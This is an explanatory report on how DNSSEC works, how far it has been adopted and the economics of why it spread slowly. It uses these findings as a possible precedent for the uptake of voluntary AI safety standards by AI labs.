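# DNSSEC's partial deployment as a precedent for the uptake of voluntary AI safety standards

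## What DNSSEC does, who has to act, and what counts as an AI safety standard

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS entries so that a computer can detect a forged or altered answer. Engineers published the first specification in 1997. DNSSEC is optional for most domain owners and internet providers, and most do without it. Hoffman (2023), in *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)*, reported estimates that fewer than 10% of website names had signatures. This slow uptake makes DNSSEC a possible precedent for voluntary AI safety standards, which governments and researchers ask the companies that build advanced AI to follow although no law requires it.

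### A lookup and a forgery

When someone types www.example.com into a phone's browser, a small program in the phone's operating system sends a request for the site's address to a resolver, a server that usually belongs to the user's internet provider or to a public service such as Google Public DNS or Quad9. The resolver starts at the top of the directory, the root, where a server replies with a list of the servers for .com. A .com server replies with the servers for example.com, and one of those supplies the address. (The online textbook for CS 161, a computer security course at the University of California, Berkeley, shows each message in the same exchange for a Berkeley address.) The resolver sends the address to the phone and keeps a copy in its cache so that it can answer the next request immediately.

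An ordinary DNS exchange does not prove who sent an answer. The DNS dates from the 1980s, when the internet was far smaller and security was not a primary concern, according to *DNSSEC*, a guide from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the naming system. A resolver can check that a reply appears to come from the address it queried, but a sender can easily fake that address. The resolver can also check that the reply repeats the query's transaction number, but that number has only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. An attacker can flood the resolver with forged replies, and the attack succeeds if one with the right number arrives before the real answer. This takes 32,768 guesses on average, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008).

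The resolver then caches the forgery and returns it to every customer who looks up the same name. Engineers call this cache poisoning. In ICANN's example, a bank customer types the bank's correct name, arrives at an imitation on the attacker's server and enters a password, which the attacker uses on the real site. The customer has made no mistake and has no sign that anything is wrong. The same attack can misdirect email.

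### The chain of trust

With DNSSEC, the resolver receives evidence along with the answer. Whoever runs a zone (a stretch of the directory under one organisation's control, such as .com or example.com) generates a pair of mathematically linked keys. The private key stays secret and makes signatures, and the public key goes into the directory, where anyone can use it to check those signatures. Each signature covers the directory entry itself and travels with it. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026) point out in *When DNSSEC goes wrong* that an entry can therefore be checked however many caches it has passed through. The three are engineers at Cloudflare, which runs DNS servers for other people's domains and a large public resolver.

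A public key that arrives from the same server as the answer proves little, since a forger can make keys too. Each zone's key needs an endorsement from the zone above. DNSSEC provides for this with three types of record:

- A DNSKEY record holds a zone's public key.
- An RRSIG record holds a signature over a set of other records, together with an expiry date.
- A DS record holds a fingerprint of the lower zone's key: a short string computed from the key, which no other key will in practice reproduce. It sits in the upper zone, under the upper zone's signature.

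Zones typically use two key pairs, a key-signing key that signs only the zone's own keys and a zone-signing key that signs everything else. The zone above, which another organisation runs, holds a fingerprint of the key-signing key that has to be replaced whenever that key changes. Keeping the keys separate lets the operator change the zone-signing key without involving the other organisation.

The root has no zone above it to authenticate its key, so resolver software comes with a copy of the key and accepts it without further proof. This is why custody of the key became a political dispute of its own.

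A signed lookup of www.example.com follows the pattern that CS 161's *DNSSEC* traces for a Berkeley address:

1. The resolver fetches the root's DNSKEY records and the RRSIG record that covers them. It checks the signature with its built-in root key, and so obtains a root zone-signing key on which it can rely.
2. The resolver sends its query for www.example.com to a root server. The reply lists the .com servers. It also contains the DS record for .com, which is the fingerprint of .com's key-signing key, and an RRSIG record over that fingerprint. The resolver checks this signature with the root's zone-signing key.
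3. From a .com server the resolver fetches .com's DNSKEY records and their RRSIG record. It computes the fingerprint of the key-signing key and compares it with the DS record from the root. If they match, the resolver uses that key to check the signature over .com's keys, and now has a reliable zone-signing key for .com.
4. The resolver sends its query to the .com server. The reply lists the servers for example.com, with the DS record for example.com and an RRSIG record that .com's zone-signing key made.
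5. The resolver fetches example.com's DNSKEY records and their RRSIG record, compares the fingerprint of the key-signing key with the DS record from .com, and checks the signature over the keys.
6. An example.com server supplies the address of www.example.com with an RRSIG record over it. The resolver checks this last signature with example.com's zone-signing key and sends the address to the phone.

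Parent zones do not sign the lists of name servers they send to resolvers. Validation still works, because an impostor who diverted a resolver to a false server could not produce signatures that match the DS record.

If .com had no signatures, an ordinary resolver could not use those of example.com, however carefully the owner had made them. Even with a complete chain of signatures, DNSSEC does not keep queries confidential or protect against attacks that overwhelm a server with traffic, according to *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements* (Arends, Austein and colleagues, 2005), the core document of the present standard.

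### Who has to act

In the worked lookup, .com already held a DS record for example.com. How that record gets there depends on who sold the domain and who runs its servers. *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, by Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues, describes this in detail.

A registry runs a top-level domain and keeps the list of names in it. The registry for .com is the American company Verisign. A registrar sells names to the public and has direct access to the registry's systems. A reseller also sells names but lacks that access, so it orders them through a registrar. The owner is the customer who buys the name. A DNS operator runs the servers that answer DNS queries for the domain. The operator may be the registrar, the reseller, the owner or a third party such as Cloudflare.

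The DNS operator creates the keys, the signatures and the DS record. But only a registrar can enter a DS record at the registry, so the record has to travel:

| Who runs the domain's servers | Route of the DS record | Hand-overs |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar | registrar → registry | 1 |
| Reseller | reseller → registrar → registry | 2 |
| Owner | owner → registrar → registry | 2 |
| Third party | third party → owner → registrar → registry | 3 |
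| Third party, where a reseller sold the domain | third party → owner → reseller → registrar → registry | 4 |

When a third party operates a domain's DNS, the record usually passes from the operator to the domain owner to the registrar before it reaches the registry. The owner, who may have no technical background, has to copy a string of cryptographic data from the operator and deliver it correctly to the registrar. If the registrar has no way to accept it, the domain cannot join the chain of trust.

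Specialists get this wrong too. In 2010 the Internet Society, a non-profit devoted to the internet's development, was about to hold a press conference to announce DNSSEC on its own domain, isoc.org, when one of Chung's co-authors noticed that the DS record was incorrect. Someone had dictated it over the telephone, and the person at the other end had mistyped it.

Since 2014, DNS operators have had a way to get the fingerprint to the registry without intermediaries. The operator publishes it in a CDS record in the domain's own zone, and the registry collects it from there. Wirewiki's *example.com CDS records* shows such a record for the domain in the worked lookup, with a fingerprint of 64 hexadecimal digits that begins C988EC42. The method works only if registries choose to look for these records, and very few did when Chung and colleagues published their study in 2017.

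If the DS record never reaches the level above, the domain has keys and signatures but no link to that level. Chung and colleagues call this partial deployment, and use full deployment for domains with all the parts in place. A resolver treats a partially deployed domain as unsigned, so its users gain almost nothing even though the operator has done most of the technical work.

### Why a resolver must refuse a bad answer

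Even fully deployed signatures protect nobody until a resolver checks them, a step called validation. A resolver that does not validate will accept a forged address for a signed domain as readily as for an unsigned one. Users can seldom make up for this, because the small program on the phone normally does no checking of its own and is, as Arends and colleagues put it, "at the mercy of" the resolver.

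DNSSEC protects visitors to a domain only if the domain's owner has signed it and the provider that runs their resolver validates signatures. Signing can involve every party in the table. Validation is simpler and, according to ICANN, requires changing a few lines in a resolver's configuration. ICANN also observes that the operators of resolvers and of domain servers have different incentives to switch DNSSEC on.

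What does a validating resolver do with a domain that has not adopted DNSSEC? It cannot refuse every unsigned answer, or most of the internet would vanish. The 2005 standard deals with this by sorting answers into four states:

- *Secure*: the chain is complete and every signature checks out.
- *Insecure*: some zone along the way has supplied signed proof that no DS record exists for the level below, so the resolver knows not to expect signatures there and accepts the answer without them.
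- *Bogus*: a DS record shows that signatures should exist, but they are missing, expired or otherwise wrong.
- *Indeterminate*: the resolver has no starting key for that part of the directory.

Without the signed proof of absence, an attacker could strip the signatures from an answer and make the domain look as if it had never adopted DNSSEC.

A resolver has to reject bogus answers because otherwise a forger could send a false address with an invalid signature and would not need a key. The resolver cannot distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. An expired signature may mean that an attacker is replaying old data or that an administrator forgot to renew it. In both cases the resolver returns the code for "Server Failure", and the site does not load for the user.

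Signing a domain gives its operator a task that the original DNS did not involve, because signatures expire and must be renewed. If the operator forgets, users behind validating resolvers can't reach the domain, while other users are unaffected. Arends and colleagues warned in 2005 that configuration errors could make entire legitimate zones unreachable. This happened to Germany's .de on 5 May 2026, when the registry published faulty signatures and validating resolvers had to reject them. The standard leaves the final decision to each resolver's operator, and Cloudflare suspended validation for .de until the fault was repaired. This restored its users' access to .de websites but left them without DNSSEC's protection against forgery there during the suspension.

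### From the first specification to the signed root

DNSSEC took a long time to become usable. According to Hoffman, the first specification appeared in January 1997 and a second in March 1999, but neither was deployed on a significant scale. The current version dates from March 2005. Sweden announced in 2007 that it had signed .se, but such efforts were isolated because the root was not yet signed. Critics often described DNSSEC as "a solution in search of a problem", according to CircleID's *The End of the Beginning for DNSSEC* (2010).

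In 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, found that cache poisoning was much easier than nearly everyone had thought. Engineers met at Microsoft's offices on 31 March to discuss a response, according to the timeline kept by DNS-OARC, an association of DNS operators and researchers. Almost all vendors of DNS software released patches on 8 July. The CERT Coordination Center's notice that day listed weaknesses that an attacker could combine. The transaction number was short, some resolvers sent several identical queries at once (which gave a forger several chances to match one), and many sent all their queries from one fixed port, a numbered channel on the machine.

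The patch made resolvers choose the port at random for each query. This gave an attacker up to about 16 more bits to guess, raising the average number of attempts from 32,768 to as many as about two billion. The CERT Coordination Center judged that the change made attacks impractical, but that ruling them out completely would require a new protocol such as DNSSEC. ISC, which develops the widely used DNS program BIND, called DNSSEC "the only full solution" in *CVE-2008-1447* (2008).

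CircleID credited the Kaminsky attack with quickly turning opinion in favour of DNSSEC. But the patch dealt with most of the danger through a software update for resolvers, which required nothing of domain owners, registrars or registries. It plausibly also removed much of the urgency of deploying DNSSEC.

Engineers then signed the root in cautious stages, according to IANA's *Launch Status Updates* (2009), a running record from the office that administers the root. ICANN and Verisign first signed it internally on 1 December 2009. Between January and May 2010 the thirteen root servers switched, a few at a time, to a version with deliberately unusable keys, so that the engineers could test whether the larger replies broke anything. They observed no harmful effects. On 15 July 2010 ICANN published the root key and the servers began to supply a root zone with working signatures. The large domains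 .edu, .net and .com adopted DNSSEC in 2010 and 2011, according to Verisign's *Domain Name System Security Extension (DNSSEC)*.

From that point the upper links of the chain were in place for .com, but owners, operators, registrars and internet providers still had to use them. Twelve years later Hoffman still described DNSSEC as "not widely deployed", with only about a third of queries to resolvers being validated. He explained that people often consider the cost of deploying it higher than the value. He nevertheless called it the best current practice for proving where DNS data comes from. A draft replacement, also titled *DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC)* (Hoffman, 2026), repeats that judgement.

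### Voluntary AI safety standards

A voluntary AI safety standard is a practice that governments, researchers or other companies ask an AI lab to follow without legal compulsion. A lab here means a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. One common form is the safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Another is testing before release, by the lab's own staff or by outsiders. Labs may also be asked to disclose information, such as test results or serious incidents, and to mark AI output so that people can recognise it. A lab can write a safety framework alone, but a mark on an image is of little use unless other companies' software looks for it. In that respect, marking is the closest of the four practices to DNSSEC.

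The question is which causes of DNSSEC's low uptake are likely to recur among AI labs. Four years before the root was ready, Ozment and Schechter (2006) argued in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* that the burden on the first adopters of such a protocol may outweigh their benefit, because each adopter's benefit depends on how many others adopt. That may be true of only some AI safety standards. A lab can test its own model without a reseller's permission, so the problem with DS records may have no counterpart there. The mismatch between who bears the burden and who is protected seems more likely to recur. Research on DNSSEC and research on AI governance have developed separately, so any answer has to be an analogy between two bodies of evidence, and it needs to be tested one cause at a time.

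## How far DNSSEC has spread: what the measurements show

In 2025 about 7% of the world's domains had a secure link to the level above, and about 36% of internet users had a resolver that checks signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). APNIC allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, and its research arm has measured validation daily since 2014. People quote both percentages as "DNSSEC adoption", but they measure different things and depend on different parties. Domain owners and DNS operators determine the share of domains, while internet providers mostly determine the share of users.

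In September 2026, about 99% of users in Ghana had validating resolvers, largely because the mobile company MTN had switched validation on, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. But Ghana's top-level domain, .gh, had no DS record in the root, so no name under it could have a complete chain of trust.

### Counting signed domains

A count of signed domains usually starts from a zone file, the registry's list of every domain under a top-level domain, with each domain's name servers and any DS records. Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues used daily copies of the .com, .net and .org files, which held 147 million domains on average, from March 2015 to December 2016 in *A Longitudinal, End-to-End View of the DNSSEC Ecosystem*. The OpenINTEL project queried each domain's own servers every day for keys and signatures, because a zone file doesn't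 show whether a DS record matches working keys.

This method has limits. On average, the servers for 9% of the domains never replied. Many registries, especially country registries, do not release their zone files, and APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023) calls an exact count of all domain names impossible in practice. A zone-file count also gives an abandoned domain the same weight as google.com.

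At the end of 2016, 0.6% of .com domains and 1.0% of .org domains had DNSSEC keys, with .net in between. The share in .org had risen from 0.75% in March 2015. These figures overstate how many domains DNSSEC protected, since 30% of the signed domains had no DS record. The Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) put the share of signed .com domains at about 0.5%, when the Dutch domain .nl had already reached about 45%.

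By September 2023, 4.3% of .com domains (about 7 million) and 5.3% of .net domains (about 675,000) were signed, according to Verisign figures that APNIC cites. Verisign may have used a different test from Chung and colleagues, but that would not explain a sevenfold rise in .com. Most of the rise came after the start of 2020, when .com had only 1.5 million signed domains.

Growth has since slowed. The security firm Whisper counted 209 million domains under generic top-level domains, which are those, such as .com and .org, that belong to no country. Its *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025) puts the signed share at 4.7% in December 2025, up from 4.6% a year earlier. About three quarters of all generic domains are in .com, so the rate for .com is probably similar. The number of signed domains grew by about 10% over the year, but the total number of domains grew by nearly 8%, so the percentage hardly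 moved. Signing has continued in 2026. Osterweil (2026), in *DNSSEC and Security Workshop*, reported 795,410 more DS records at the end of February than in early October.

### The 2025 scan of 287 million domains

Misell, Steurer and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, looked well beyond .com. They combined zone files for the generic domains with those of several countries, and filled gaps with names from public logs of website certificates. They then queried the servers of 287.6 million domains, all under top-level domains that had themselves adopted DNSSEC. Leaving out domains that did not respond at all, they sorted the rest into four groups:

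| State of the domain | Domains | Share | What a validating resolver does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DNSSEC | 268.1 million | 93.2% | Accepts the answer unchecked |
| Correctly signed and linked | 15.8 million | 5.5% | Checks the answer and accepts it |
| Signed, but with no DS record above | 3.1 million | 1.1% | Treats the domain as unsigned |
| Fails validation | 640,000 | 0.2% | Refuses the answer |

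For every 25 domains that passed validation, one failed. Some of the failing domains belonged to customers of operators that do not offer DNSSEC, but still had a stray DS record at the registry.

The 3.1 million partially deployed domains made up about one in six of those with some form of DNSSEC. The proportion in 2016 was 30%, but the two studies covered different sets of domains. Some of the 3.1 million were not failed attempts to adopt DNSSEC. The website builder Wix accounted for more than a third of the total, and Misell and colleagues suspect that it was testing DNSSEC before a wider launch. Another 160,000 were Cloudflare domains whose owners had apparently switched DNSSEC on and then off again. Cloudflare keeps signing such domains after their DS records are removed.

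The rates varied widely between DNS operators. GoDaddy, the largest, ran 56 million of the domains and had correctly signed 0.2% of them. Seven of the twenty largest operators did not offer DNSSEC. But the rate was 45% at Google Domains, which now belongs to Squarespace, and 44% at the French hosting company OVH, both of which sign domains by default. Together they had 5.7 million of the 15.8 million correctly signed domains, more than a third. Google Domains alone had 4.5 million, enough to explain much of the jump in .com after 2020 if most of those domains are in .com.

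The 5.5% found here is lower than APNIC's 7% most likely because the scan missed many domains. Misell and colleagues could not obtain the zone files for .de and .nl, so they used certificate logs, which capture only 43% to 80% of such a zone. APNIC's figures for .com imply about 380 million domains worldwide, which leaves some 90 million outside the scan. The two estimates would agree if about 12% of those had full DNSSEC, which is plausible given how many .nl names are among them.

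### Counting users who validate

Validation is harder to observe, because it happens inside resolvers that mostly refuse queries from strangers. APNIC gets round this by buying online advertisements. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains the method. Each time a browser displays the advertisement, a short script tries to load two web objects from two domain names that exist only for that test. One name has a valid signature and the other has a deliberately broken one. APNIC runs the only servers for both, so its logs reveal what happened:

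- If the resolver requests the keys and DS records for both names, and the browser loads the object with the valid signature but not the other, APNIC counts the user as validating.
- If the resolver requests the keys but the browser loads both objects, APNIC counts the user as partially validating. The device probably has a second resolver that does not validate, and turned to it when the first one refused.
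- In all other cases, APNIC counts the user as not validating.

Each advertisement uses new domain names, so cached copies cannot distort the result. APNIC runs 15 to 20 million of these advertisements a day and weights the results by each country's number of internet users, because advertising reaches some countries far more than others.

The weakness of APNIC's method is that it infers validation when a browser doesn't load the second object, which can also happen because the browser lost its connection. Chung and colleagues raised this objection and noted that researchers can seldom test the same user twice. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, describes a similar problem in *Rolling the Root Key* (2026), which used a more elaborate test of whether resolvers had learned the next root key. When he added one more address to the script and tightened the criterion to match, the share of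 validating users who appeared to have the key fell from 17% to 12%. He suspected that the longer script was making more browsers drop out. The basic validation test is simpler and uses a valid name as a control, but a change of one or two percentage points in its results still deserves some caution.

Counting resolvers instead of people gives a very different result. Chung and colleagues reached 59,513 resolvers through a commercial network of volunteers' and customers' computers, and found that 83% requested DNSSEC records but only 12% validated them. Treating such requests in server logs as validation would therefore overestimate it about sevenfold. A resolver count also gives a machine that serves one laptop the same weight as one that serves millions of people.

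In 2012, a coarse APNIC test found that 1.6% of users used only validating resolvers, and a better test at the start of 2013 put the share at about 3% (The ISP Column, 2013). Google's public resolver had validated only when a query asked for it, but in late March 2013 it began to validate every query that did not opt out (APNIC, 2013). By July the world figure had risen from 3.3% to 8.1%, mostly because of Google, according to *Over 8% Of Internet Users Now Use DNSSEC Validation, per Geoff Huston* (York, 2013).

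Growth stopped for about eighteen months in 2017 and 2018. *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers*, from the .nl registry SIDN, reports that Huston blamed ICANN's postponement of the first change of the root key. The rate then passed 25%, mainly because a few large Asian providers switched validation on. It reached 30% in 2023, with about half of that coming from Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers, and 36% in 2025.

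Some providers have turned validation off, which is as easy as turning it on. Huston's 2025 slides, *Some DNSSEC Measurements*, list four cases under the heading "Turning it OFF": Romania, where 9% of users were validating, Portugal (10%), the South African provider Telkom (7%) and the Norwegian provider Altibox (4%). The figure for Altibox's competitor Telenor was 98%, so national conditions can hardly explain the difference. Huston's explanation is that some providers see no clear case for validation.

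### How often signing and validation coincide

A protected lookup needs both signing and validation. Suppose that the two are independent, so that validating users are no likelier than others to visit signed domains, and that people visit all domains equally often. The share of user–domain pairs with protection is then

0.36 × 0.07 = 0.0252, or about 2.5%.

Neither assumption holds. Several European countries have high rates of both signing and validation, and people there presumably visit many local sites, which raises the true figure. But some of the most popular domains lower it, since google.com, amazon.com and microsoft.com were all unsigned in 2023.

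Query data from a large resolver can correct for differences in how often names are looked up. Cloudflare shares such data from its public resolver, 1.1.1.1, with APNIC, which checks whether each name is signed. In 2023 just under 3% of queries were for signed names, and Huston gave the same figure in 2025. The twenty most queried unsigned names alone received over a tenth of queries. If 36% of users validate and 3% of queries are for signed names, DNSSEC protects about 1% of lookups, less than half of the simple estimate.

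Whisper's count seems to contradict this, with 12.6% of popular sites signed, nearly three times the general rate. But the count gives equal weight to every site it includes from a list of the top million, while queries cluster on a few names near the top. It also covers only 143,509 of the million.

Cloudflare publishes its own breakdown on its statistics site, Radar. In February 2025, more than 80% of queries to 1.1.1.1 were for domains without DNSSEC, according to Belson, Rodrigues and colleagues in *Some TXT about, and A PTR to, new DNS insights*. The remaining queries, less than 20%, include invalid signatures and other errors as well as signed domains, so they give only an upper limit on the signed share. TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), a vendor's reading of the Radar data, puts the signed share at about 8% in 2025. At that share, DNSSEC would protect about 3%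 of lookups, slightly more than the simple estimate. Radar classifies the resolver's answers, whereas APNIC checks the queried names itself, so the two may sort some traffic differently. APNIC's method is better documented, but a range of 1% to 3% is safer than either number.

TechnologyChecker also misreads a Cloudflare Radar measure when it reports that only 0.57% of queries were "validated end to end". Cloudflare Radar defines the measure as the share of queries where the domain is signed and the user's device either encrypted its query or indicated that it could handle DNSSEC data. It therefore concerns the connection between device and resolver. Cloudflare's resolver validates by default whether or not the device requests DNSSEC data, and nearly 90% of its queries come from devices that don't.

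All these query figures describe one company's users. Belson and colleagues note that the figures leave out encrypted queries from Mozilla and some other large platforms. The figures also count queries rather than visits. A device has to look up a name again whenever its stored copy expires, so sites with short expiry times generate extra queries.

### In what sense adoption has stalled

Validation rose by about six percentage points between 2023 and 2025, while signing is growing more slowly. APNIC describes the growth of both rates as "inching". At the 2025 pace of a tenth of a percentage point a year, the generic domains would need half a century to reach 10% signed.

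Such projections assume smooth growth, but neither curve has been smooth. Google's change to one resolver service more than doubled the world's validation rate in about four months. In 2016 a single operator signed 11,026 .org domains in just over two weeks, enough to create a visible step in the .org chart. A flat year may mean only that no large company changed a default. The strongest evidence that adoption has "stalled" is APNIC's query-weighted share, which was 3% in both 2023 and 2025. That share depends heavily on the few companies that run the busiest names, and Huston thinks they fear an outage caused by DNSSEC more than a forgery.

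A single headline number hides the difference between signing and validation. *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*, an opinion piece on CircleID, criticizes people in the industry for giving the validation rate, a figure in the 30s, when asked how many domains are signed. The mistake makes domain owners look five times as willing to sign as they are.

Counts of AI labs can mislead in a similar way. If half of all labs published a safety framework, those frameworks could cover nearly all AI use or almost none, depending on which labs published them. Many of the largest operators have declined to sign their domains with DNSSEC, so the low signing rate is not simply due to small, unskilled owners who never got round to it. Google has validated other people's signatures since 2013 but still had not signed google.com ten years later.

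## Economic theory: why a useful standard may fail to spread

Google may be sensible to validate other people's signatures while leaving google.com unsigned. A party that weighs only the benefits and drawbacks to itself can find validation worthwhile but not signing. Ozment and Schechter's 2006 model of such decisions shows how a technology that would leave everyone better off can fail to spread even though nobody makes a mistake.

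### Winners, losers and the first adopter

In the model, each user i pays a fixed cost cᵢ to adopt and receives a benefit bᵢ(A), where A is the set of users who have adopted. The user adopts when bᵢ(A) exceeds cᵢ. Ozment and Schechter assume that the benefit never falls when others adopt.

Adoption makes society better off if the adopters' total benefits exceed their total costs, but some adopters may still lose. Suppose adoption costs three users 2 each, and their benefits if all three adopt are 5, 5 and 1. Together they gain 11 − 6 = 5, but the third user loses 1. Ozment and Schechter call an adopter whose benefit at least covers the cost a winner, and any other adopter a loser. The winners could compensate the losers, but this is hard to arrange when the gains are spread over many people. A government could instead order the losers to adopt, but it would then have to pay their costs or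 face their resistance.

In 2006 it looked as if DNSSEC might leave registries worse off. Olaf Kolkman, who co-chaired the engineering group responsible for DNS extensions, had calculated that full deployment could double or triple the bandwidth a registry needed, and he saw "no obvious immediate benefits" for registries. Verisign would probably have had to buy more memory to hold signatures for the 40 million names then in .com. Ozment and Schechter nevertheless left registries out of their detailed analysis, because a registry's benefit does not depend on how many others adopt DNSSEC and because ICANN or a government could require registries to adopt it. Leaving them out was reasonable, since the largest registries had signed their zones by 2011.

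A standard can fail to spread even if nobody would be worse off once everyone had adopted it. In Ozment and Schechter's model, users can see who has adopted, can switch instantly and lose nothing by waiting. Adoption therefore spreads only if users can be ordered so that each one's benefit on joining exceeds the cost of adopting. If nobody would gain by adopting first, nobody adopts, which Ozment and Schechter call the bootstrapping problem.

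*On incremental deployability* (2018) describes the same situation as a stag hunt, a standard example in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts the others will cooperate goes after hares. Some network operators seem to reason this way. *Creating a Secure Underlay for the Internet* (2022) surveyed operators about securing the routes that traffic takes between networks. Many were interested in security but saw no financial benefit in the investment, which the paper calls "a self-fulfilling prophecy of low adoption rates".

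### The tipping point

To draw the benefit as a curve, Ozment and Schechter make two simplifications. The benefit depends only on x, the share of users who have adopted, and not on who they are. It is also the same for every user. They consider two shapes for the curve. Under Metcalfe's law, the value of a network to each member is proportional to the number of other members, which gives a straight line. Andrew Odlyzko and Benjamin Tilly had argued that later members add less than earlier ones, which gives a logarithmic curve. Ozment and Schechter prefer this second shape:

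B(x) = ln(1 + Qx), where Q = e^M − 1

M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted. The constant Q ensures that B(1) = ln(e^M) = M.

The tipping point x* is the share of adopters at which the benefit just equals the cost c:

1. ln(1 + Qx*) = c
2. 1 + Qx* = e^c
3. x* = (e^c − 1) / Q = (e^c − 1) / (e^M − 1)

Until adoption reaches x*, the next user would lose by adopting. Beyond that point, each new adopter makes adoption more attractive to the rest, and the technology spreads without help. The table shows this for M = 3 and also includes the straight-line curve, for which x* is approximately c/M. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of DNSSEC.

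| Cost c | Tipping point, logarithmic curve | Tipping point, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 17% |

Every user in the table would gain from full adoption, since even the highest cost is below 3. Reducing the cost from 2 to 1 lowers the tipping point on the logarithmic curve by almost three quarters. But the shape of the curve matters as much as the cost, and nobody knows which shape fits DNSSEC.

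The tipping point also rises if M, the benefit of DNSSEC over the next best protection, shrinks. With a cost c of 1, reducing M from 3 to 1.5 raises the tipping point from 9% to 49%. If M falls below c, there is no tipping point, because the benefit would not cover the cost even at full adoption. The 2008 patch against cache poisoning improved the next best protection, so it must have reduced M.

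DNSSEC has two groups of adopters, domain owners who sign and users who validate, whom Ozment and Schechter compare to video rental shops and owners of video recorders. Each group benefits more when more of the other adopts. In 2025, 36% of users validated, so a domain owner would get about 69% of the full benefit of signing under the model's logarithmic curve for M = 3. Only 7% of domains were signed, so users would get about 28% of the full benefit of validation. Signing should therefore be more attractive than validation, yet it lags far behind. A shortage of validating users is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Signing may cost much more than validation, owners may gain little from it even when every user validates, or they may not weigh costs against benefits at all.

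### The extra difficulty of authentication

Authentication means proof of who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. If every honest sender signed, a receiver could treat any unsigned message as a forgery. While many honest senders do not sign, an unsigned message may be either genuine or forged. Ozment and Schechter give the example of Bob, who receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, Bob should reject it. If she has never adopted signatures, he should accept it. He cannot choose correctly without knowing which is true. (Marks on AI output have the same weakness, because the absence of a mark does not show that a person made the image.)

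Signatures give Bob almost no protection if he accepts all unsigned mail, but if he rejects it, he loses contact with everyone who has not adopted them. That loss is greatest at the start, when almost nobody has adopted. Suppose, again for illustration, that losing contact with everyone counts as a loss of 5, and that this loss shrinks in proportion as others adopt. For M = 3 and c = 1, the tipping point then rises from 9% to about 67%.

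DNSSEC largely avoids this problem because the zone above a domain supplies signed proof of whether the domain has a DS record, as if Bob had a trustworthy list of everyone who signs. A resolver can therefore start validating without losing access to the unsigned majority of domains.

The escape is only partial, because a validating resolver still loses contact with signed domains whose operators have made a mistake, and the list makes validation easier without giving the first domain owner any reason to sign. An early commentator on CircleID also noted that even if a domain is signed and the resolver checks the signatures, the connection from the resolver to the user's device remains open to attack. The commentator thought that owners would not pay for protection that worked only "most of the time".

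### Six remedies

Ozment and Schechter describe six ways past the bootstrapping problem. Each changes the benefit b, the cost c or the share of adopters x.

| Remedy | What it changes | Use for DNSSEC, as seen in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Global mandate | Raises b for everyone, since adopters avoid a penalty | None: US policy was against regulation, and US law could not bind other countries |
| Partial mandate | Raises b for one group, whose adoption raises x for the rest | Federal agencies, and possibly banks |
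| Bundling | Raises b by adding the benefit of a second product, and c by adding its cost | DNS records that tell browsers or mail servers to insist on authentication |
| Adoption inside one organisation | Raises x among people who mostly deal with one another | Distribution of employees' keys for email and logins |
| Coordination | Raises x through an agreement to adopt together | Joint adoption by financial firms |
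| Subsidy | Lowers c | Public money for free DNSSEC software |

Under the formula, a subsidy of 1 to every user lowers the cost from 2 to 1 and the tipping point from 33% to 9%. A bundled product that brings every adopter an extra net benefit of 1 lowers the tipping point by the same amount, because only the difference between benefit and cost matters. A partial mandate has to cover enough users to reach the tipping point. If the tipping point is 33% and the mandate covers 20%, adoption stops at 20%.

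Ozment and Schechter's example of adoption inside one organisation is SSH, a program administrators use to control distant computers. A company that switched to SSH got nearly the full benefit immediately, whatever other companies did. Organisations also used IPsec, a general system for encrypting internet traffic, for their private networks, but this did not benefit outsiders or lead them to adopt it. Credit card companies imposed a partial mandate by requiring online merchants to use HTTPS, the secure version of the web's protocol, but by 2006 this had not led the rest of the web to adopt it.

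Ozment and Schechter expected that a federal mandate, bundling and software subsidies would together bring DNSSEC to most of those who would benefit from it, but they would not say how quickly, which makes the forecast hard to refute. Low uptake twenty years later could mean that the remedies were too weak, or that for most domain owners the benefits would not justify the expense and effort. The software subsidy may also have been aimed at the wrong group, because it helped developers but left owners and registrars to manage the keys. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) names price incentives as the main reason for high uptake under the Czech, Swedish, Norwegian and Dutch domains.

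### Costs, knowledge and the single registrar

The model treats the cost of adoption as a fixed sum, though Ozment and Schechter allow that it might fall as others adopt. DNSSEC also has recurring costs, such as renewing signatures, which give adopters a reason to abandon it. The model does not include this possibility, but several internet providers have switched validation off.

The cost also depends on who deploys DNSSEC. Ozment and Schechter observe that once a DNS operator supports it, each additional customer adds little cost. An operator with a million customers can therefore sign each domain far more cheaply than its owner could alone. The companies that sign by default seem to confirm this. These operators decide for all their customers at once, whereas in the model each user decides separately.

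A second assumption is that users know their own costs and benefits. Ozment and Schechter did not think this was true of ordinary internet users, few of whom understood the security features they already had. They expected validation to reach these users through routine software updates. They did expect domain owners to create demand, and registrars and DNS operators to respond to it. A registry manager who commented on the CircleID article described "complete apathy" among registrars and network operators, who told him that end users were not asking for DNSSEC.

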